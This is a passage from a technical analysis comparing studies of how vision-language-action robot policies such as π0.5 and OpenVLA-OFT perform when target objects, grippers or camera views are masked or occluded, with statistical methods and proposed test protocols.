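| 320 | 400 | 76% to 84% | one setting across all 40 tasks |
| 1,600 | 2,000 | 78% to 82% | five staleness settings for one camera |

Even a perfect score in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. The physical results in *LIBERO-VPro* are this uncertain because they use ten trials per condition. Its main simulated results are less uncertain because they combine hundreds or thousands of trials.

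Pooling trials across task groups reduces the margin of error. *PerturBot* (2026) reports a success rate of 40% ± 30 points for a fine-tuned π0.5 on one group of tasks, and 42% ± 14 points over all five groups. For a version without the wrist camera, it reports 20% ± 25 points on one group, a range that includes impossible negative rates. A Wilson interval avoids this problem because it always stays between 0% and 100%.

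Pooling results across tasks makes sense when the question is about average performance under one condition and the tasks respond in similar ways. If the tasks respond differently, the average can mislead. In MAIL-Bench, π0.5 lost its third-person cameras 30% of the way through tasks that it had completed with clean images. It still succeeded in all 30 trials of turning on a tap, but in none of the 39 trials of moving an object from a counter to a cabinet. Jiang and colleagues report an average success rate of 34% for that condition, which includes zeros for three tasks that π0.5 never completed with clean images. Without those tasks, the average would be 41%.

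Comparing clean and disturbed trials from the same starting position gives a better measure of a disturbance's effect, because some positions are harder than others. This is straightforward in LIBERO, where each task has a numbered list of starting states, according to RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation*. The policy's random seed should match too. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* advises fully rebuilding the simulator between trials when reproducing benchmark results, because the faster reset can produce slightly different images.

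Suppose a policy succeeds from 45 of 50 starting positions with clean images and from 38 with a mask. A test that treats these results as two independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the drop could plausibly be chance. Now suppose the mask turned eight successes into failures and one failure into a success. McNemar's test, which uses only the nine starting positions where the outcome changed, gives a p-value of about 0.04.

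Pairing made a similar difference in MAIL-Bench. Two versions of GR00T N1.5 scored 0.438 and 0.462 overall, with overlapping 95% intervals. When Jiang and colleagues compared the versions on the same scenes, the interval for the difference was 0.008 to 0.044, which excludes zero.

MAIL-Bench analyses only the scenes in which the clean run succeeded. This keeps a policy's general ability from dominating the result, but it leaves out scenes where the clean run fails and the disturbed run succeeds. A partly random policy would also lose some of its successes without any disturbance, and repeating the clean run once with another seed shows how many.

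Evaluating one policy on MAIL-Bench takes 60 to 70 hours on a single consumer graphics card. For π0.5, that time covers 4,158 runs, or roughly one a minute. At the same speed, the 196,000 episodes in *LIBERO-VPro* would take about 3,000 hours, although its tasks and models differ. For a smaller test, I would reduce the number of disturbances before the number of starting positions.

### Record more than success

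In its tests with distractors, *LIBERO-VPro* also records whether the gripper touched the target, the distractor, both or neither. This separates a robot that reached for the wrong object from one that missed everything.

In *Is Success All You Need?* (October 2026), Higham, Izzo and colleagues examined how robots move when they succeed. They tested π0.5 and another VLA, VLANeXt, on all four LIBERO suites with the seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus, but tested OpenVLA-OFT only on the Spatial suite. Each task had 50 clean trials, and most altered versions of a task had two trials.

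For every successful trial, they measured its duration, the length of the arm's path and the total opening and closing of the gripper. They also measured jerk, which is high when the arm's acceleration changes abruptly:

mean jerk = average over t of ‖ x(t+3) − 3x(t+2) + 3x(t+1) − x(t) ‖ / (Δt)³

Here x(t) is the gripper's position at step t and Δt is the time between steps. For each task, they calculated the percentage change from the clean trials and tested whether it was statistically significant. They took the median change over the ten tasks in each suite.

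When the third-person camera moved in the Spatial suite, π0.5 and VLANeXt had almost the same success rate, but their movements differed considerably.

| Measure | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Change in duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Change in mean jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Change in gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

Extra gripper movement often suggests repeated grasps. In one successful trial, π0.5 dropped the bowl and picked it up again. Movement can also get worse when success hardly changes. With a new background, π0.5's success rate in Spatial trials fell from 98.8% to 97.1%, but its gripper movement rose by 26.4%. On the Long suite, success with a new background rose slightly, from 94.6% to 96.9%, but jerk also rose by 8.2%.

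Across 63 combinations of model, suite and disturbance, larger drops in success tended to go with more gripper movement (correlation 0.56), longer trials (0.52) and more jerk (0.43). Path length showed no clear relationship with the drop in success. Success is therefore only a partial guide to movement quality and can't replace measuring it directly.

Because Higham and colleagues analysed only successful trials, the clean and disturbed groups may contain different starting positions. If a disturbance turns the clumsiest successes into failures, the remaining successes can make the policy look smoother than it is. Higham and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why movement sometimes became more consistent under a disturbance. Some disturbances also change the task, since an arm that starts in a different position may need a longer path even if it moves well.

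The study did not include masks or stale frames, which would avoid the second problem because they leave the physical scene unchanged. A tester could compare movements from the same starting position in pairs where both trials succeeded, and separately report the pairs where only one succeeded.

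## Testing with the target object or its destination hidden

Three studies from 2026 hid the object that a robot had to pick up, and their results differ widely. π0.5's success rate fell by 4 percentage points in *LIBERO-VPro*, by 60 points in scenes from Li and colleagues' LIBERO-Occ benchmark where an obstacle stood in front of the object, and by 76 points in the harshest test in *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026). OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by 6, 61 and 60 points, respectively.

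The tests remove different amounts of information about the object's location. Many of the masks in *LIBERO-VPro* leave part of the object in view or hide it for only part of a trial. Li and colleagues also withhold the wrist camera, and Shi and colleagues paint over the whole object in every view. These differences probably explain much, but not all, of the gap. *LIBERO-VPro* doesn't state what fills its masks or whether they cover one camera view or both, so the published descriptions aren't enough to fully reconcile the results.

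### How the three tests hide the object

*LIBERO-VPro* masks the target object in eight settings and the receptacle in another eight. In each group, four settings vary how much of the item is masked and four vary the timing of the mask. The published score for each group appears to be an average over all eight settings, since the percentages fit 3,200 trials per model (eight settings, 40 tasks, and ten trials per task in each setting).

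Shi and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the image VLAs rely on. They locate the target's pixels with the simulator's object labels, replace all of them and pass the edited image to the policy. They do this in every camera view that shows the target, with three kinds of fill:

- Background colour, sampled nearby or estimated, removes the object's appearance and weakens its outline.
- Black removes colour and texture but can leave a dark silhouette where the object is.
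- A mosaic of coarse blocks removes fine detail but keeps the object's position and rough shape.

Li and colleagues put a physical occluder between the third-person camera and the target instead of editing the image. They score severity as the share of the target's visible pixels that the occluder hides, so a bowl that fills 1,000 pixels without the occluder and 300 with it scores 70%. Of the 2,000 scenes, 900 hide the object to be moved, 750 hide the receptacle and 350 hide both.

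In the main LIBERO-Occ tests, the policy receives only the third-person image. The models still succeed in 88% to 96% of clean trials, so Li and colleagues presumably trained them for a single camera.

| | *LIBERO-VPro* | Li and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hides the target | image mask | simulated object | image mask |
| Fill | not stated | none | background colour, black or mosaic |
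| Camera views | not stated | third-person only, wrist view withheld | every view showing the target |
| Share hidden | 25% to 100% | varies by scene | 100% |
| π0.5, clean and object hidden | 97.2%, 93.4% | 90.0%, 29.8% | 86.6%, 10.2% to 57.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, clean and object hidden | 97.0%, 91.3% | 95.8%, 35.2% | 96.2%, 36.0% to 77.8% |

### Results for hidden objects and hidden receptacles

All six models in *LIBERO-VPro* succeed in at least 81% of trials when the target object is masked, and five of them succeed in at least 87% when the receptacle is masked.

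| Model | Clean | Object masked | Receptacle masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 91.3 | 54.3 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 84.7 | 96.8 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 93.4 | 91.1 |

On LIBERO-Occ, success fell by 31 to 52 points on average across all scenes. The loss depended heavily on which item was behind the occluder. The UniVLA in this table is a model that handles images and actions as one sequence of tokens.

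| Model | Clean | All occluded scenes | Object hidden | Receptacle hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.3 | 57.1 | 47.8 | 81.9 | 28.0 |
| OpenVLA | 92.7 | 40.7 | 28.9 | 67.5 | 13.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8 | 48.0 | 35.2 | 77.9 | 16.6 |
| π0 | 89.3 | 49.3 | 40.8 | 70.8 | 25.1 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 67.9 | 9.7 |

The two studies mostly agree that hiding the receptacle does less harm than hiding the object. Li and colleagues suggest that grasping needs a precise position, while a robot can often succeed even if it puts something down a little off-centre. The mix of tasks may also contribute, because the models succeeded in only 16% to 23% of occluded trials on the Long suite, and whichever type of occlusion is more common there will look worse. The paper doesn't break the types down by suite.

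In *LIBERO-VPro*, LaWAM did slightly worse with the receptacle masked than with the object masked. OpenVLA-OFT did much worse, losing 43 points from its clean score. One bad setting can't explain that loss. Even if the model had failed every trial in three of the eight settings and lost nothing in the other five, it would have averaged 61%, which is higher than its actual score. On LIBERO-Occ, OpenVLA-OFT had the second-best score with the receptacle hidden, so it doesn't seem to be unusually bad at placing objects on receptacles it can't see.

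The appearance of the mask may be the problem. When Shi and colleagues painted the background black and left the robot and task objects visible, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite fell from 99.8% to 47.4%, compared with 95.0% for a mosaic background. If *LIBERO-VPro* uses black masks, a large patch over a basket or cabinet might disrupt the model in a similar way.

The next table gives the results for the three fills, averaged over the four suites. X-VLA is a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters.

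| Model | Clean | Mosaic | Black | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.6 | 57.5 | 40.8 | 10.2 |
| OpenVLA | 69.5 | 55.6 | 53.2 | 21.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 | 77.8 | 48.9 | 36.0 |
| X-VLA | 97.5 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 76.1 |

X-VLA tolerates hidden objects far better than the other three models on LIBERO, so a study's choice of models can change its conclusion. But on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, background fill cut X-VLA's success from 79.2% to 27.1%.

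Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the Long suite with background fill, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in every trial of putting a book into a desk caddy, in 4% of trials on one other task, and in none on the remaining eight. A different selection of ten tasks could have given a very different average.

### The fill and the average

A black patch over the object still reveals its position, which a background-coloured patch mostly hides. When Shi and colleagues changed only the fill from black to the background colour, π0.5 and OpenVLA each lost a further 31 points, OpenVLA-OFT lost a further 13 and X-VLA a further 12.

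But performance still fell sharply with black fill, by 46 points for π0.5 and 47 for OpenVLA-OFT, compared with 4 and 6 points under the masks in *LIBERO-VPro*. Even if those masks are black, the fill alone can't explain the difference.

Unfamiliar black pixels are also unlikely to have caused most of that damage. When Shi and colleagues painted the robot's arm black but left the gripper visible, π0.5 lost only 5 points and OpenVLA-OFT 4. These two models apparently cope with a black shape in the image if it doesn't cover something they need. OpenVLA is an exception, since it lost 48 points from the same change.

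*LIBERO-VPro* describes models as often successful under severe occlusion, but it gives no separate score for the 100% mask. Averaging across settings explains more of this success. Half of the settings vary how much of the object the mask covers, and a policy can probably still locate a bowl from a quarter of its pixels. Some schedules may hide the object only after the robot has grasped it.

The averages do set a lower limit on that score. Assume that the eight settings count equally and that no mask improves on the clean success rate. Then

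success with full mask ≥ 8 × average − 7 × clean success

Success under full masking would be lowest if full masking caused the entire drop in the average and the other seven settings caused none. For π0.5, that lower limit is 8 × 93.41 − 7 × 97.2, or about 67%. For OpenVLA-OFT, it is about 51%. π0's limit is close to zero, so its 81% average is compatible with failing almost every trial in which the object was completely hidden.

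With black fill in the tests by Shi and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT scored 49%, close to its lower limit, so averaging could explain the whole gap for this model. That would require that neither the 75% mask nor any of the four schedules lowered its score, which seems unlikely. π0.5 scored 41% with black fill, well below its lower limit of 67%, so some other difference between the studies must affect its score.

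### The second camera

LIBERO-Occ hides the object from the third-person camera, so a wrist camera might still show it. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the models a real wrist view, which raised success by 22 to 46 points in occluded scenes but only 2 to 8 points in clean ones.

The wrist camera becomes valuable when the third-person image no longer shows the target. The large performance drops on LIBERO-Occ are therefore partly due to withholding the wrist view, and a robot with both cameras would probably see smaller drops.

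Even the largest gain would raise π0.5 from 40.6% to only about 86%. Li and colleagues also tested their own model, which normally predicts the wrist view, with a real wrist image. It succeeded in 93% of clean trials and 74% of occluded ones. On the Long suite, occlusion reduced its success rate from 89% to 40%. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so it may not show a hidden object until the arm is already nearby.

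The contradiction tests in *LIBERO-VPro* weaken one possible explanation for the models' success under masking, that only one view was masked and much of the success came from using the other camera. In one test, the two views conflict about whether an object exists, presumably because it appears in only one image, and the models succeeded only 47% to 69% of the time. On a physical robot, with the target hidden from the third-person camera but visible to the wrist camera, π0.5 fell from ten successes in ten trials to three on a pick-and-place task and none on a simpler moving task.

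Hiding the object from one camera therefore did much more harm in these tests than the target masks did on average, although the tasks may differ. The reason could be how the hidden area was filled. The one-camera test would work best if the object vanished completely, whereas an ordinary mask may leave a visible patch. This explanation would fit the difference Shi and colleagues found between background and black fill, but *LIBERO-VPro* doesn't describe the image editing for either test.

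### The occluder as an obstacle

Some of the performance drop on LIBERO-Occ may come from distraction or collisions. Replaying the original demonstration in each scene can't rule this out, because a replay follows recorded movements and doesn't use the images.

An extra object can do a lot of harm if it is in the arm's way. In *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 lost 3 to 9 points when another object resembled the target in type, colour, shape or use, and 61 points when an object was in the arm's usual path. LIBERO-Occ places its occluders on the camera's side of the target. The arm may approach from a different side, so the risk of collision probably varies between tasks.

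The receptacle scenes give a rough idea of how much the occluder's presence matters, because they also contain an unfamiliar object but leave the object to be grasped visible. Success in these scenes was 6 to 25 points below each model's clean average, compared with 40 to 64 points below when the occluder hid the object to be grasped. If the occluder is about equally distracting in both cases, distraction explains less than half of the loss when the object is hidden. This estimate is crude because an obstacle next to the object may also make grasping harder.

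Li and colleagues found that success usually fell as the occluder hid more of the target. This also suggests that losing sight of the target matters, though larger occluders take up more space too. None of the three studies tried the better control of putting the same occluder at a similar distance from the target but to one side, where it hides nothing.

### What remains unexplained

π0.5 did not perform normally in the masking experiment by Shi and colleagues, even with clean images. It succeeded in 75.0% of clean trials on the Long suite and 80.0% on the Goal suite. In another experiment in the same paper, the unmodified model reached 93.5% and 96.0% on those suites. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

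This can't explain the whole effect of masking. Background fill reduced success from about 96% to 13.0% on the Object suite and 7.8% on the Spatial suite. The tested version of π0.5 also didn't include joint readings in its prompt, which may have made it more dependent on the images. But OpenVLA-OFT did receive joint readings, and it still lost 60 points with background fill.

The Spatial suite has another puzzle. Its target is a black bowl, so painting it black should change rather little. Yet success fell from 95.8% to 23.0% for π0.5 and from 92.8% to 35.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. There are at least three possible reasons:

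- The policies may recognise the bowl by its shading and texture, which a flat black shape doesn't have.
- With the correct bowl painted over, the second, identical bowl may be the only thing that still looks like a bowl. The drop with black fill was much smaller on the Object suite, where each task has a different target.
- The mask may cover more than the bowl. Shi and colleagues describe the target as the object being manipulated, but they derive the mask from annotations of task-relevant objects, which could include the plate.

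If the mask also covers the plate, the third possibility, then the most comparable LIBERO-Occ scenes are those that hide both items. π0.5 succeeded in 9.7% of those, almost the same as its 10.2% with background fill.

The evidence best supports the conclusion that most of these policies keep working when the target is partly covered or hidden for a limited time, and probably also when a visible patch still marks its position. There is less support for the broader claim that they don't need to see the target. π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT fail in most trials when the target blends into the background in every view, or when an occluder hides it from the only camera, though X-VLA's results on LIBERO show that not every model does. High success with a masked object may also come from a spatial prior.

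A direct test would run the checkpoints from *LIBERO-VPro* with full masks throughout each trial, using black and background-colour fills in turn, in one view and in both. If π0.5 still succeeded in more than 67% of trials with both views masked in background colour, the difference would have to come from the model versions or how they were run.

### What to report with an occlusion result

Anyone who publishes an occlusion result should state at least the following:

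- The fill, and whether the mask follows the object's exact outline. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the choice between mosaic and background colour changed π0.5's success rate by 47 points.
- The camera views that are masked or withheld, and which views the policy used in training. A policy trained with one camera and a policy that has just lost one of its two cameras are different cases.
- The share of the target that is hidden in each view, with a separate success rate for complete masking. For physical occluders, the tester should give the measured percentage at the start and, if possible, at the moment of grasping.
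- The timing of the mask, especially whether the object disappears before or after the robot picks it up.
- The items that the mask covers. It should be clear whether these include the receptacle, and whether an identical object remains in view.
- The clean success rate of the same checkpoint, and whether the policy also receives joint readings.
- Results for each task, since one easy task can account for most of an average.
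- A control with the same patch or occluder in a place where it hides nothing important.

If only a few tests can be run, the first should mask the target completely with background colour in both camera views, and the second should apply the same mask only in the third-person view. The first measures how well the policy does when the images reveal almost nothing about the target's position, and the second shows how much the wrist camera helps.

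## Testing with the gripper and contact point hidden

In *LIBERO-VPro*, hiding the gripper or the point where it touches an object did more harm than hiding the object itself. All six models did worse, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 16%. Shi and colleagues also erased the gripper from the images and found that π0.5 depends heavily on it. But in their tests OpenVLA-OFT lost only about 3 points, and three of the four models did far worse with the object hidden than with the gripper hidden. Some policies need to see the gripper, but the two studies don't support a general rule.

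### How far success falls

The interaction-cue masks in *LIBERO-VPro* cover either the gripper or one of the two contact regions. The table gives the average over all these masks. The last column is the lowest success rate each model could have had with the target object completely masked, calculated as in the previous section.

| Model | Clean | Interaction cues masked | Object fully masked, lowest possible |
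|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 16.2 | 51 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 71.6 | 1 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 47.5 | 67 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 69.4 | 55 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 70.4 | 0 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 69.1 | 58 |

Masking the gripper was the most harmful of the three in every model. The paper shows this in a bar chart, not a table, but the worst result can't be higher than the average. OpenVLA-OFT therefore succeeded in at most 16% of trials with the gripper masked, and π0.5 in at most 48%. Both figures are below the lowest possible result for a fully masked object, so hiding the gripper harmed these two models more than hiding the whole object did. For the other four, the possible ranges overlap, so hiding the whole object could have been just as harmful.

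Masking the contact regions also reduced success, at least for OpenVLA-OFT. If the three regions count equally, its average success rate across the two contact masks was at most 24%. That upper limit assumes it failed every trial with the gripper masked. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 71% for π0.5.

These comparisons are slightly uneven because some masks probably don't apply to every task. The published percentages fit 690 trials per model, or a multiple of that, but not the 1,200 trials that testing three masks on all 40 tasks would give. *LIBERO-VPro* doesn't report the size of the masks.

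### Why the gripper might matter more than the bowl

In the running example, a policy with a spatial prior can guess where the bowl is, and the guess stays equally good until the robot touches the bowl. The gripper, however, moves at every step. To grasp the bowl, the policy has to close the gap between them:

e(t) = b − g(t)

Here b is the position of the bowl's rim and g(t) is the position of the fingers at step t. After one movement, the gap becomes

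e(t+1) = e(t) − u(t) + d(t)

where u(t) is the movement the policy commanded and d(t) is the part of it that the arm failed to make. A policy that sees both the fingers and the bowl can measure the remaining gap and correct it. Without that view, small errors add up, and an initial guess that was two centimetres out is still two centimetres out at the rim. That may be close enough to bring the arm to the bowl but not to grasp it.

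*LIBERO-VPro* offers a similar explanation: policies fill in a missing object from what they have learned about the task and its layout, but they need visual feedback around the gripper. This is plausible, but neither study measured the gap or showed that the robots missed in this way.

The gripper's appearance may also indicate how far the task has progressed. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, receives only the current images and has no memory of earlier ones. If the fingers are hidden, images from just before and just after a grasp may look much the same, and the policy might lift the arm without the bowl. Recordings of the gripper commands would show whether this happens.

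Proprioception can replace part of the missing view. Joint readings give the gripper's position, g(t), and show how far the fingers are open. If the bowl is visible to the fixed camera, a network that has learned to convert image positions into the arm's coordinates could combine the bowl's position with g(t) to work out the distance between the gripper and the bowl. Fingers that stop before fully closing also suggest that something is between them.

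Joint readings contain no information about the bowl, so they can't show that it moved when a finger touched it, that it is slipping, or that the robot is holding the wrong bowl. The wrist camera can help because it moves with the gripper. The bowl's position in its image shows the gap between the gripper and the bowl even when the fingers are masked, unless the mask also covers the bowl.

It isn't fully clear which of the tested models had joint readings. The official LIBERO versions of OpenVLA-OFT appear to use them, since *AVA-VLA* (2026), which builds on those versions, fine-tunes the component that processes joint readings. π0 also uses them, but the version of π0.5 that Shi and colleagues tested did not. *LIBERO-VPro* doesn't list these inputs for any of its models, including the three WAMs.

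If the tested versions of OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both received joint readings, proprioception doesn't explain the results well, because these two models had the lowest and highest scores when interaction cues were masked.

### Hiding the gripper and the rest of the robot separately

Shi and colleagues masked the gripper, the rest of the robot and the whole robot in separate tests, using the same method as for the target object. The table shows the percentage of successful trials when the masked area was filled with the background colour, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

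| Model | Clean | Gripper hidden | Rest of robot hidden | Whole robot hidden | Target object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.6 | 33.7 | 79.7 | 30.4 | 10.2 |
| OpenVLA | 69.5 | 17.2 | 23.0 | 0.1 | 21.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 | 93.4 | 91.3 | 77.9 | 36.0 |
| X-VLA | 97.5 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 60.8 | 76.1 |

For π0.5, the gripper is the most important part of the robot to keep visible. Hiding it lowered the success rate by 53 points, while hiding the rest of the robot lowered it by 7. This agrees with *LIBERO-VPro*, where masking interaction cues roughly halved the same model's success rate.

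The original OpenVLA depends on the whole robot being visible. Its success rate fell by more than 45 points when either part was missing, and with the whole robot erased it succeeded in only one of 1,200 trials. Painting the robot black instead of erasing it raised the success rate to only 3.5%.

OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA lost only a few points when one part of the robot was hidden, but 18 and 37 points, respectively, when the whole robot was. The visible part probably helps the models locate the hidden one, as an arm that ends just above the bowl shows roughly where the gripper must be. Joint readings may explain why OpenVLA-OFT lost less than X-VLA with the whole robot hidden, since Shi and colleagues list proprioception as an input only for OpenVLA-OFT, but the models also differ in many other ways. On SimplerEnv, X-VLA lost only 3 points with the whole robot hidden, so how much it relies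 on seeing the robot also depends on the tasks.

These tests are the closest available comparison at equal severity, because the fill, the camera views and the share hidden are the same for the gripper and the object. For both π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, hiding the object reduced performance more than hiding the gripper, the opposite of the result in *LIBERO-VPro*. The difference was larger with black fill, which lowered π0.5's score by 7 points when applied to the gripper and by 46 when applied to the target object.

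The results for OpenVLA-OFT are especially hard to reconcile. With the gripper hidden, it succeeded in 93% of trials in one study and at most 16% in the other. Both studies ran hundreds of trials or more, so chance can't explain the difference.

The shape of the mask might explain the 16% result. Shi and colleagues masked the gripper region using the simulator's object labels. A larger patch could also hide the bowl during the grasp, especially in the wrist view, where the fingers are close to the camera. OpenVLA-OFT also did unusually badly in *LIBERO-VPro* when the receptacle was masked, so the way that benchmark draws its masks may disrupt this model in particular. Running the same checkpoint with a tight mask and then a larger mask would test whether the shape matters. Until someone runs that test, the 16% is weak evidence that OpenVLA-OFT needs to see its gripper.

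### Attention to the gripper and the object

Shi and colleagues also measured which parts of the image the models attend to. When a network computes an action, it gives each image patch a weight, and these attention weights form a heat map over the image. The researchers took the tenth of the patches with the highest weights, H, and compared them with the patches M that cover a chosen region:

overlap = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

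The result is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no patches. For example, an image with 256 patches has about 26 in H. If the gripper covers 20 patches and 9 of them are in H, the overlap is 9/37, or 0.24.

On the Long suite, attention overlapped more with the robot and object together than with the object alone (0.22 versus 0.14 for π0.5, and 0.20 versus 0.15 for OpenVLA). Shi and colleagues read this as attention to the whole area of interaction, but a larger region also scores higher by chance. If the top patches were scattered at random, the overlap would be about 0.03 for a region covering 5% of the image and 0.06 for one covering 15%.

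The scores for the gripper alone were 0.24 for π0.5 and 0.22 for OpenVLA, higher than for the object or the rest of the arm. Other measures were less consistent. The patch with the most attention was on the gripper in 50% of OpenVLA's steps but only 17% of π0.5's. For π0.5, it was more often on the object, in 42% of steps.

High attention doesn't prove that a model uses what it attends to. Later layers may discard the information, and a patch's vector may already contain information from other parts of the image. π0.5 also directs between 28% and 45% of its attention to a marker at the start of the text, which shows no part of the scene. Masking gives better evidence of use because researchers change the input and measure what the robot does.

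Another way to test whether a model uses an input is to block its attention to that input. When Shi and colleagues stopped π0.5 from reading the image while it generated actions, its average success rate fell from 96.9% to 1.0%. OpenVLA's fell from 70.5% to 23.4% with the image blocked. Blocking π0.5's attention to the instruction at the same stage lowered its success rate by only 1.3 points, but this doesn't mean that it ignored the instruction, because it had already combined words and images by then.

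This attention-knockout test shows that π0.5 relies on visual information up to the point where it produces an action. The test removes the gripper, bowl and background together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures under this artificial change with failures that occur naturally.

### Why a blackout during the grasp does little harm

*LIBERO-VPro* found that temporarily filling the whole frame with black or noise had little effect during the grasp, although losing the image then should be especially harmful if the policy needs visual feedback at the point of contact. The corruption did more harm during reaching, transport and the moments before placement, though the amount varied widely between models. OpenVLA-OFT was more sensitive early in the task, while π0 and LaWAM were more sensitive after the grasp.

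Success rates under temporary corruption, averaged over all its settings, ranged from 68% to 86%. π0.5 scored 83%, compared with 48% when a mask hid only the interaction cues. A short loss of the whole image can therefore do less harm than a small mask, perhaps because the mask stays in place longer.

*LIBERO-VPro* doesn't explain why the grasp is different. The following explanations are conjecture.

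The robot may have already planned the grasp, in which case the corrupted images arrived partway through an action chunk and never reached the model. If a policy executes n actions per prediction and the corruption starts at a random moment and lasts k steps, a corrupted image reaches the model with probability k/n, for k ≤ n.

The value of n varies even for one model. Hugging Face evaluates π0.5 on LIBERO with ten actions per prediction, while *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) uses a π0.5-based setup that predicts ten actions but executes only five. A three-step blackout would reach the model 30% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

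Action chunks protect every phase in this way, so they can explain the difference only if the grasp is also shorter than the other phases. Closing the fingers might fit within a single chunk, whereas reaching for the bowl and carrying it to the plate take several. *LIBERO-VPro* doesn't state how long the interruptions last or how many actions the robot executes per prediction, so the published results aren't enough to test this explanation.

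The timing of the phases could matter more. If the benchmark starts the grasp phase when the fingers reach the bowl, the policy has already lined them up and only needs to close them. It would then have made its visual corrections during reaching, where corruption did more harm. The result would therefore be consistent with the policy needing visual feedback at the point of contact, slightly before the grasp phase begins.

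Some failed grasps are also easy to correct. If the fingers miss the bowl during a short blackout, the policy can try again when the image returns. But a bowl that the robot drops during transport may roll out of reach or land upside down.

A tester could separate these explanations by making the interruption equally long in every phase and recording how many corrupted images reached the policy. Repeating the test with one action per prediction would remove the protection that action chunks provide. If a blackout during the grasp then did much more harm, committed actions would be the main reason it did less harm before. Another test could black out the image over the last few centimetres before contact, which would cover the final alignment however the phases are defined. Until such tests are done, the result is poor evidence that a robot can safely lose its cameras during a grasp.

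### Unfamiliar images or missing information

The wrist camera is mounted right behind the gripper's fingers, so they are probably visible in almost every training demonstration. A policy might also fail because an image without a gripper is unlike its training data, even if it could have done the task without seeing the gripper.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 79.9% of trials with a black gripper, compared with 33.7% when the gripper blended into the background. On the Object suite, the figures were 97.4% and 3.2%. Both grippers look unfamiliar, but the black one's silhouette still shows where it is. In these tests, losing the gripper's position did far more harm than an unusual appearance alone, which did little.

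But missing information can't explain everything. On the same suite, π0.5 did better with the whole robot erased (26.4%) than with only the gripper erased (3.2%), although erasing the whole robot removes more information. With 500 trials per figure, the difference is far too large to be chance. Seeing an arm with no gripper may mislead the policy more than seeing no arm.

OpenVLA had a similarly odd result on that suite. It succeeded in 72.0% of trials with a black gripper but only 3.7% with a mosaic, even though the mosaic preserves more of the gripper's appearance.

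Training a second copy of the policy would separate the two effects. It would learn from the same demonstrations with the gripper erased from every image, so that such images were no longer unfamiliar. The total loss then splits into two parts:

- The original policy's success on clean images minus the new copy's success on erased images measures the lost information.
- The new copy's success on erased images minus the original policy's success on the same images measures the unfamiliarity.

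Suppose the new copy of π0.5 succeeded in 75% of trials with the gripper erased. Of the 53 percentage points that the original model lost, about 12 would be due to missing information and 41 to unfamiliarity. The split would be imperfect, because the new copy might learn to infer the gripper's position from the arm, which the original never had to do.

Another test needs no training. The tester draws a normal-looking gripper three centimetres to the left of its true position, so the image still looks familiar. If the robot then reaches about three centimetres too far to the right, it must be steering by where it sees the gripper. If it still grasps the bowl, it is getting the gripper's position from somewhere else, such as joint readings or the other camera. The tester should therefore shift the gripper in one view at a time and record where the fingers close as well as whether the trial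 succeeds.

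## Telling visual robustness from memorised positions

A policy that picks up a bowl hidden from its cameras may have inferred the bowl's position from other visible evidence, or reached for where the bowl stood in training. Moving the bowl distinguishes these explanations. In *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 succeeded in 93% of trials with the target masked, but in only 22% when the target had moved and another object stood in its old place. Its success with hidden objects therefore probably depends heavily on a spatial prior. Other tests show that π0.5 can often follow an object that has moved a moderate distance, so it doesn't simply replay one path.

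### Five runs and how to read them

The procedure uses the same model version, tasks and random seeds in five conditions:

1. Clean: the object is visible in its usual place.
2. Hidden: the object is in its usual place, and a mask covers all of it in every camera view.
3. Moved: the object is visible in a new place, and its old place is empty.
4. Replaced: the object is visible in a new place, and a different object (a same-position distractor) stands in the old one.
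5. Moved and hidden: the object is in a new place, masked in every view.

A policy should fail the last run because the images don't show where the object is. If it succeeds, it must be getting the position some other way, such as from the outline of the mask.

The table assumes that the policy does well in the clean run.

| Hidden | Moved | Replaced | Moved and hidden | Most likely explanation |
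|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | low | low | The policy goes to the usual place even when it can see the object elsewhere. |
| high | high | high | low | It follows a visible object and uses the usual place when it can't see one. |
| high | high | low | low | It can follow the object, but goes wrong when something else stands in the old place. |
| high | high | high | high | The mask leaks the position, or the object didn't move far enough. |
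| low | high | high | low | It needs to see the object and has no useful prior. |
| low | low | low | low | It needs a visible object in a familiar layout. |

The new position must be too far from the old one for the old movement to succeed by luck, but still within the arm's reach. Instructions that name a location need extra care. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the ramekin, moving only the bowl makes the instruction inaccurate.

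With ten trials on each of LIBERO's 40 tasks, the five runs take 2,000 episodes, or about 33 hours at one episode a minute. Recording where the fingers first close adds a lot of information at little cost. The tester can then fit

shift of the closing point = β × shift of the object

where β is near 1 if the gripper follows the object and near 0 if it returns to the usual place. Suppose the bowl moves 20 centimetres and the fingers close 15 centimetres from the old position. The trial fails, but β is 0.75, so the policy clearly responded to the bowl's new position.

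### What the runs show for π0.5

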